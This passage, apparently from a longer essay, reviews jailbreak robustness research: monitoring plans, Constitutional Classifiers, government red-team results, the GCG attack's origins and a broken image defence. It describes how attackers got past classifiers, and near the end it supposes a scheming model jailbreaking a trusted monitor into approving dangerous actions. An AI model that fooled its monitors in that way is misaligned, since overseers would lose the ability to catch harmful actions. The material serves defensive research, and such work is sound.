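Having many attackers would also make it more likely that at least one succeeds. If 200 people each had a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one escaped. Greenblatt anticipated this objection and proposed that a company with more than three open FBI investigations should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

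Cybercrime needs a different plan, because a company cannot remove programming ability from its main model and may be unable to check every customer's identity. Greenblatt thought the model would mainly make hacking cheaper, as long as it was not vastly better than human hackers. He guessed that letting through no more than 100,000 malicious requests might keep the damage below $100 million. Monitoring could therefore let through far more requests about hacking than about biological weapons.

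O'Gara objected that the monitors are models too, and attackers can fool them. Without them, people would have to read everything. By his estimate, human review for a subscriber who sends ten requests a day would cost $6.25 a month, against a subscription price of $20, even if reviewers spent 15 seconds on each request and earned $5 an hour. Automated monitors would cut this cost by 99% if they could safely discard 99% of requests, but attacks on detectors often succeeded at least half the time.

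Greenblatt replied that those attackers had been able to keep trying, and that his monitors needed to catch only 5% of dangerous requests. O'Gara accepted that Claude 2 would probably manage this, though he worried about new attacks and models that accept images. Both thought more robust monitors would help, but they still disagreed about how much robustness a company needs. Neither could cite a public test of the whole scheme.

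### Classifiers around the model

A year later, Anthropic published a test of the monitoring part. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one classifier to check requests to a chatbot and another to check its replies. Either could block the exchange. They aimed to stop *universal jailbreaks*, here meaning methods that get detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in one subject.

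The training data comes from a *constitution*, a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of school chemistry and restricts advice on buying controlled chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each kind of content. Other programs translate and paraphrase them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks. The team added harmless questions to keep the classifiers from blocking too much.

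The second classifier reads the reply as the chatbot writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability p that the complete reply will be harmful. Training minimises

λ · L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t₁…tₖ)), summed over every position k

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a standard penalty for a wrong probability. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier close to an ordinary language model. If p passes a threshold, the system stops the reply at once. It cannot undo that decision, so during training the team gradually changed p from the current estimate to the highest estimate so far in the reply.

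For the first test, the team invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. A language model graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

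None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five. Sharma and colleagues believe the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so these numbers may overstate how much useful information got through.

But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so no company could have used it. The team then built a practical version that targeted questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the chatbot alone and 4.4% of the time when classifiers guarded it. The classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

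Another experiment separated the contributions of refusal training and the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues took a tenth of the prompts from the contest and ran them again on different systems:

| System | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Chatbot without refusal training | about 16% |
| Chatbot with refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

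The first figure is low, probably because participants changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Even so, refusal training stopped few of these attacks and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. This supports Greenblatt's view that the chatbot itself need not be robust. It also supports O'Gara's reply, because the protection came from classifiers the team had trained on many attacks, much as image researchers had trained their networks.

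### A public contest

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded chatbot for a week. According to Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the chatbot to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

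Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate how much their classifiers would hinder someone building a weapon. It assumes that each step of the work needs a separate answer, and that an attacker gets a detailed one 60% of the time. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team called the model illustrative because real steps are not independent. The extreme case of dependence is a universal jailbreak, which an attacker can use at every step. Greenblatt's formula also assumes independence.

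However, the contest left out the part of his plan meant to deal with this. Participants averaged about 900 chats each and could continue after the classifiers blocked them. An automatic grader also told them whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the answer. Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. The result shows that determined people can find a universal jailbreak if they can practise freely, but not how many would succeed if Anthropic banned them after a few attempts.

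### A cheaper successor

After more testing, Anthropic found that attacks could get past the two classifiers because one read only the request and the other only the reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. It needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

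They first put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the larger classifier makes the final decision.

In the final system, a *linear probe* replaces the small classifier. It uses the activations that the chatbot has already computed while writing its reply. At each token it calculates a score

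z = W · ψ + b

where ψ contains the activations from all layers, and W and b are learned. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion weights takes about eight billion.

Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange and a harmless one may start with the same words, so ordinary training would teach the probe to be unsure about a perfectly harmless opening. The team averaged the score over 16 tokens, giving z̄, and weighted the loss at each token by

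wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s

With this weighting, tokens that the probe scores as harmless have little effect on training, while a confident false alarm has a large effect. The constant τ controls how sharply the weights differ.

The final system passes about 5.5% of exchanges from the probe to a separate classifier and combines their scores, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The probe and classifier worked better together because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. Greenblatt had proposed using varied monitors for this reason. The probe also uses internal signals of harm that can survive a jailbreak.

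Cunningham and colleagues paid attackers to try to make each system answer eight questions. They counted a *high-risk vulnerability* when a single attack got the system to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

| System | Cost relative to the older classifiers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
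| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. Anthropic puts the final system's extra computation at about 1% of the chatbot's own. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. The drop is about a third when measured against the older design as rebuilt for this comparison.

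The gain in robustness is less certain, because it rests on very few successes. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If discoveries were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different chatbots, and the rewards and questions changed between some of the tests.

In 1,736 hours, no attacker in the contest found a universal jailbreak for the final system. No one in the contest found one that got the version with a small classifier to answer all eight questions either, but experts outside the contest did, using automated tools and much effort. Specialists can therefore find attacks that paid volunteers in a contest miss.

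### How long experts need

Government testers are among those specialists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of tests, many done with the companies' cooperation. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks extracted were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

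The effort needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. In tests of biological misuse on two models released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the first and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. A publicly known attack worked on the first model, but the second required a new one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) called time a rough measure of effort because it depends on the attacker's skill. The institute expects a beginner to need much longer.

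The improvement is narrow. According to the same talk, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Companies had concentrated their defenses on a few dangerous subjects, where Greenblatt and O'Gara would both have wanted the most protection.

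In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported what it believes was the first fully automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. This supports O'Gara's warning that monitors robust enough today may not remain so. Davies also said the institute's attacks became more sophisticated each time the defences improved.

Cybercrime safeguards remained weaker in 2026. According to The Decoder, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for testing. Citing the GPT-5.6 system card, the security company Penligent reports that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI said it had fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

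Those jailbreaks worked during long tasks in which the model used tools on its own. This weakens Greenblatt's estimate for cybercrime, which he based on the number of requests. If one request can start hours of work by an AI agent, 100,000 malicious requests could do far more damage than he assumed.

FAR AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak, using attacks that covered chemical, biological and cyber misuse. FAR AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol does not contradict the institute's findings, because OpenAI had patched the reported attacks before release and FAR AI's figure does not rule out more expensive attacks.

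Safeguards that take a lot of time, effort or money to break may deter some attackers, even if none is perfect. But attackers can choose among companies, so the least protected model that is capable enough to help them limits how much the other companies' safeguards protect the public.

### Whether better models become robust by themselves

Greenblatt thought it plausible, though he was very unsure, that the first dangerously powerful models would be much more robust than 2023's models even without new methods. So far there is little sign of this. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a test of difficult science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies saw a slight upward trend, but credited most of the progress to companies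 that had invested in defences.

Larger models are better at detecting attacks when they have been trained to do so. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data, and the larger ones caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms. More training data also helped. These findings are compatible with the results for chatbots, because greater size makes a chatbot better at answering questions in general, whereas it lets a classifier learn more from examples of attacks.

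It is harder to tell how much reasoning contributes. The institute lists OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules before they answer, among the measures that preceded the improvement in safeguards. Companies also added classifiers and fixed known jailbreaks faster in the same period, so the hours experts needed to break the safeguards do not show which measure worked.

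### Models that anyone can download

Greenblatt made an exception for models with open weights, because nobody can ban a user who runs a model on their own computer, and the user can switch off any monitor that comes with it. O'Gara had made the same exception for robustness, since users can also fine-tune an open model until it stops refusing. The institute confirmed in its tests that both were right. It found that basic techniques can cheaply remove refusal from open models, and that developers cannot repair a weakness once people have downloaded the weights.

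The institute cites external estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in late 2025. If that gap persists, safeguards on a closed model delay wide access to a dangerous ability only by months. The institute argues that this delay still gives governments and companies useful time to prepare.

There is early evidence that developers can prevent an open model from learning some dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data, without losing much useful knowledge. The institute considers it unclear how precise this filtering can be. Greenblatt's plan for biology also started with filtering, the only part of the plan that could still have an effect after a company publishes the weights. But someone who has the missing data could then train the model on it.

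## Whether the earlier dismissal cost the field tools, people or time

Most of today's chatbot safeguards came after the public had started to jailbreak chatbots. They might have come sooner if more safety researchers had valued robustness work before 2023. But machine-learning and security researchers were doing that work anyway, so the field lost only what safety researchers would have added.

### The parts of GCG that already existed

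The best evidence that tools came late is that GCG's components were already years old. In 2017 HotFlip used gradients to rank text swaps, in 2019 Wallace's team optimised a single trigger across many texts, and in 2020 AutoPrompt measured the actual effect of the most promising tokens. When Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt with GCG's objective, it made Vicuna comply with 95 of 100 harmful requests and Llama 2 with 45.

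For Vicuna, at least, the missing tool was not a better search method. A month earlier ARCA, a newer method than AutoPrompt, had made Vicuna produce a toxic target only 8% of the time. The two tests also counted success differently, so the gap does not measure the effect of any single change. But the affirmative opening probably explains much of the gap. Zou and colleagues took that idea partly from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, who could not have found it without chatbots that refused requests.

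Zou and colleagues asked why nobody had built such an attack before, given that their method was simple and mostly borrowed. They guessed that habit was part of the reason. Earlier attacks on language systems mostly tried to fool text classifiers, whose correct answer depends on the text. An attacker who turns a film review into gibberish has not shown that the classifier misjudged the review. Researchers therefore tried to keep the altered text close to the original, and may have carried this habit over to chatbots. But an aligned model should not give harmful instructions however the request is worded, so an attacker can use gibberish. Zou's team added that only recent models had become powerful enough for anyone to want such material from them.

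Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because Wallace and colleagues had already used gibberish to make GPT-2 write racist text in 2019, and AutoPrompt's best prompts were also gibberish. Neither team was working with a model that refused requests, which fits the point about recent models better than it fits habit.

Image researchers had also worked out how to test a defence, in papers anyone could read. Yet Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these lessons "seem to have been overlooked" in work on language models, and they considered adaptive testing there worse than it had been for images a decade earlier. Safety researchers who had ignored the image papers may share the blame. But researchers building image defences kept making the same mistakes long after the reviews, as Carlini's one-character fix to a 2024 defence showed, so knowing the literature was evidently not enough to prevent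 them.

More work on image defences would probably have added little. If fifty safety researchers had each written two papers a year for five years, they would have added 500 papers to the nine thousand that Carlini counted in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, or about 6%. Much of that work would not have carried over to chatbots either, because guarantees such as those from randomised smoothing need a limit on how far the attacker may change the input.

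Safety researchers could have made more difference by choosing other problems. Redwood's 2022 project had already dropped the limit on how much an attacker could change an input. A few similar projects on language models that refuse requests might have brought the June 2023 test forward by some months.

### Who wrote the 2023 papers

Fifteen people wrote the two papers that applied adversarial examples to aligned models, and two of them, Carlini and Nasr, co-wrote both. The table gives an example of earlier work on attacks, defences or privacy for eight of the fifteen.

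| Author | Affiliation in 2023 | Paper | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini | Google DeepMind | Both | All three reviews of broken image defences |
| Milad Nasr | Google DeepMind | Both | Attacks that reveal whether a model trained on a given record (2022) |
| Florian Tramèr | ETH Zurich | June | The 2020 review of thirteen defences |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | June | Mądry's 2017 paper on adversarial training |
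| Christopher Choquette-Choo | Google DeepMind | June | Removing the influence of chosen training data (2021) |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon, Bosch Center for AI | July | Provable robustness (2018) and randomised smoothing (2019) |
| Matt Fredrikson | Carnegie Mellon | July | A training method with a robustness guarantee (2021) |
| Zifan Wang | Center for AI Safety | July | The same 2021 method |

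The June paper's other authors were Matthew Jagielski, Daphne Ippolito and Katherine Lee of Google DeepMind, Irena Gao of Stanford, Anas Awadalla of the University of Washington, and Pang Wei Koh of both Google DeepMind and the University of Washington. Andy Zou, the July paper's first author, was at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety.

Much of the expertise in jailbreak research clearly came from work on image robustness. The wider field had kept training people in that subject regardless of what safety researchers thought of it, and they turned to chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. This is the main reason to doubt that the dismissal left the field short of people.

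The July paper, which reported the subject's best-known result, also had two authors from the Center for AI Safety, so not all safety researchers had dismissed the subject. The US military and the National Science Foundation paid for part of the work.

The June paper is somewhat better evidence for the charge of neglect. Carlini and colleagues called attacks on aligned text models an "understudied problem", and none listed an affiliation with a safety organisation. Refusal training was largely an alignment technique, so one might have expected safety organisations to run this worst-case test first. Steinhardt and Jones had come close to this test with ARCA earlier that year, but they used models without refusal training.

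### Money and contact between the fields

Grant records show that at least one major funder of AI safety took robustness seriously before the chatbot attacks. Open Philanthropy recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Mądry's research at MIT and $330,000 for Kolter's at Carnegie Mellon, describing both grants as support for work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

Its other grants went to David Wagner at Berkeley, who had co-written two of the reviews with Carlini, and to Matthias Hein and Wieland Brendel at Tübingen. It also supported Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford, Robin Jia at the University of Southern California, Cihang Xie at Santa Cruz, and Aditi Raghunathan, first at Berkeley and then at Carnegie Mellon. The first grants to the nine researchers total about $4.0 million, and second grants to Xie and Raghunathan bring the total to $4.4 million.

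The grants with known dates began well before GCG. Open Philanthropy first supported Xie in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* dates Jia's grant to August 2021. The money was modest for a field that produced thousands of papers, but it went to leading researchers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI safety had dismissed the subject.

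Nobody can tell from grants how many students avoided robustness because people they trusted thought it a waste of time. Small signs suggest that the two communities had drifted apart. One reader of alignment posts said it took them a long time to realize that "adversarial examples" in those posts did not mean small changes to an input. When Carlini spoke to alignment researchers in 2024, he called himself "one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment in this room", although he had co-written both of the 2023 papers.

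People have since moved between the fields quickly. Alexander Robey, who led the work on SmoothLLM, finished a doctorate on adversarially robust deep learning in 2024. He then joined Kolter's group and became affiliated with Gray Swan, a start-up that tries to build AI models that resist attack. Carlini has moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. If there was a shortage of people in 2023, new jobs and new interest could soon reduce it.

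### What safety researchers worked on instead

Any time spent on robustness would have meant less time for other work. In 2017 Christiano and Amodei, who had co-written the 2016 list of safety problems, published a method for training AI systems with a reward model that learns from people's preferences. By 2023 this had become the usual way to align a chatbot, according to Zou and colleagues.

This complicates the argument that safety researchers should have worked on robustness instead. If Christiano and Amodei had spent 2017 on image defences, chatbots that refuse harmful requests, including the models GCG attacked, might have arrived later, though someone else might have developed the method. The refusals it produced were also shallow, and a colleague who specialised in attacks could have told its developers so. But one person could do both kinds of work, as Christiano did.

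The comparison seems less clear for other projects. Hendrycks and Steinhardt spent part of 2020 and 2021 on a test of whether language models could predict people's ethical judgements, and Zou and colleagues report that the models' ability was promising but incomplete. It would be hard to argue that this test mattered either more or less than an early attack on refusal training.

The robustness specialists also had other interests. Carlini, Nasr and Tramèr worked on privacy attacks in 2022, while Choquette-Choo studied how to make a model forget some of its training data. Approval from alignment researchers might not have drawn them away from those problems before there was a chatbot to attack.

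### How much earlier the attack could have come

Researchers outside the large companies could have attacked Vicuna and Llama 2 at most a few months earlier than they did. GCG appeared eight months after ChatGPT. A white-box attack like GCG needs an aligned model with public weights. Vicuna could not have existed before ChatGPT because its developers trained it on ChatGPT conversations, and Llama 2 came out in the same month as GCG.

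Companies had more time, because they could attack their own models before release. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant in April 2022, fifteen months before GCG. AutoPrompt was two years old by then. A team with access to the weights and a strong interest in worst-case behaviour could probably have found working adversarial prompts that year. It would still have needed to think of a good target, and the early models may have been harder or easier to attack than Vicuna. A year or so is a reasonable upper estimate of the delay the dismissal caused here.

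An earlier warning might have persuaded companies to put separate classifiers around their first chatbots instead of relying on refusal training. But users shared hand-written jailbreaks soon after ChatGPT's release, and this cruder warning did not immediately lead to strong safeguards.

Even an early attack might not have led quickly to better defences. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples that other language models had written, translated and disguised, and the models of 2020 would have been much worse at these tasks. A lack of interest in robustness therefore only partly explains the delay in building such safeguards.

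### Image robustness as a small version of alignment

Stanislav Fort, an independent researcher, argued in 2024 that safety researchers should still work on images. He saw the image problem as a smaller case of alignment. In both, people try to teach a machine something they know but cannot write down, such as how to recognise a tortoise or what they value.

Models trained on examples succeed on typical inputs. But the space of possible inputs is so large that mistakes can be too rare for random tests to find, yet numerous enough for a deliberate search to find easily. Fort expected general AI systems to fail this way too. He thought images were a good place to develop ideas that researchers could later apply to alignment, because they are a more limited problem with established benchmarks.

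If Fort is right, the dismissal deprived safety researchers of an easier problem to practice on, though others were already working on it. Carlini's remark about nine thousand papers was meant to steer alignment researchers away from any problem that includes adversarial examples. Fort quoted the remark but thought that alignment includes them anyway, so someone has to solve the easier version.

In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan also proposed a classifier inspired by human vision as a solution. It processes several copies of a picture at once, each at a different resolution and with random noise. Several layers of the network then each score every class. For each class, a step called CrossMax adjusts the scores and keeps the third-highest across the layers, so an attacker who fools only one or two layers cannot decide the result.

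The defence seemed to need no adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, with perturbations kept within the usual limit of 8/255. When they attacked a blank picture until the classifier assigned it to a particular class, people could recognise features of that class in the result. This suggested that the classifier relied on the same patterns that people do.

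Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Carlini, Tramèr and Hein, tested these claims in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). They first checked the original attack on a version of the classifier altered so that every picture had an adversarial example nearby. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that the defence worked.

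They then trained the defence with its authors' code and attacked it more strongly. Each row from the fourth onwards adds one change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, the standard test | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Search on a copy that averages the layers' scores, then attack the real classifier | 32.6% | 22.2% |
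| Average the gradient over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Of the changes added to projected gradient descent, searching on a copy of the classifier lowered accuracy the most, by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10. CrossMax made the gradient unreliable for finding adversarial pictures, so Zhang's team replaced CrossMax with a plain average in the copy. The search then succeeded, and many of the pictures it found also fooled the real classifier. All of these techniques were already known, most of them from the reviews of 2018 and 2020.

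The first version of the test also had a mistake. It ran several attacks in a row and measured the limit each time from the previous attack's output, so the changes could add up to far more than 8/255. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some changes reached 160/255, twenty times the limit. He wrote that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when the limit is properly enforced.

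Zhang and colleagues thanked him and corrected their results, and the table shows the corrected figures. The 11% accuracy is far below what Fort first claimed, but it is better than an ordinary classifier's near-zero score, so his wording is defensible. The team used only 100 test images and could not test the larger and adversarially trained versions because the code for those versions was not public.

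One failed defence does not refute Fort's comparison between images and alignment, and the episode supports part of his case. Within about five months, researchers had published the defence, found its weakness, measured its robustness and caught an error in the measurement. Carlini doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model. Work like this is very good practice for safety researchers learning to test claims of robustness.

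The hope that a solution for images would carry over to language models has less support. Fort's defence depends on resolution, which text does not have, and its pictures show that a plausible sign of success can be misleading. Zhang's team confirmed that some of the adversarial changes looked meaningful to people, yet the classifier was still easy to fool. Sensible-looking reasons for a language model's refusals would be equally weak evidence that it is safe in the worst case.

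Zhang and colleagues also defended returning to old ideas, noting that adversarial training had worked only after researchers carefully revisited an approach that others had tried and wrongly dismissed. That history is a reason to be wary of confident dismissals in general, including dismissals of robustness research by people in AI safety.

### Later judgements

No prominent safety researcher appears to have written that ignoring robustness before 2023 was a mistake. Some researchers have changed their minds in print, but on narrower points, mostly why robustness matters or how hard it is.

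One researcher from Redwood's injury-classifier project later gave a new main reason for robustness research. A company might use a weaker, trusted model to review the actions of a stronger model it does not trust. If the stronger model is secretly working against the company, it could write text that jailbreaks the reviewer into judging a dangerous action safe. The researcher had not thought of this during the Redwood project, which aimed to make models themselves less likely to cause a catastrophe.

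This resembles Gleave and McLean's argument about helper models, which the researcher rejected. In their cases, a helper's errors mostly do gradual damage, and the researcher thought robustness unimportant where no single failure is catastrophic. The new concern is that a few failures could cause a disaster at once. A scheming model might also get very few attempts, because the company could notice the first ones and respond, whereas chatbot users can try thousands of prompts. On this view, the earlier scepticism was right about much of the field but wrong about one important use.

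A longtime advocate of robustness research, replying in the same discussion, had become more optimistic about language models. Progress on images was still extremely slow, but the advocate thought text might be much easier to defend. Later results have been mixed. Attackers broke twelve published defences in 2025, but experts came to need hours instead of minutes to jailbreak some commercial systems for biological misuse.

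Other researchers have grown more pessimistic. The 2025 paper by Rando's team called adversarial problems harder to solve and evaluate. It appeared at a 2026 conference under a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. Rando's team blames the lack of progress on vague goals, unlimited attackers and poor evaluations, all of which would have troubled safety researchers who had started earlier.

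They accept two reasons to do the research. One is to expose real security problems, for which a clear demonstration of harm is enough, even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. The other is to understand how attacks and defences work, for which they recommend small, formally defined problems like those in the image papers. They also present the opposing view, that researchers are right to leave toy problems behind and face real attackers, and reply that a field that cannot solve the small problems has little hope of solving the larger ones. Fort gives a similar reason for working on images.
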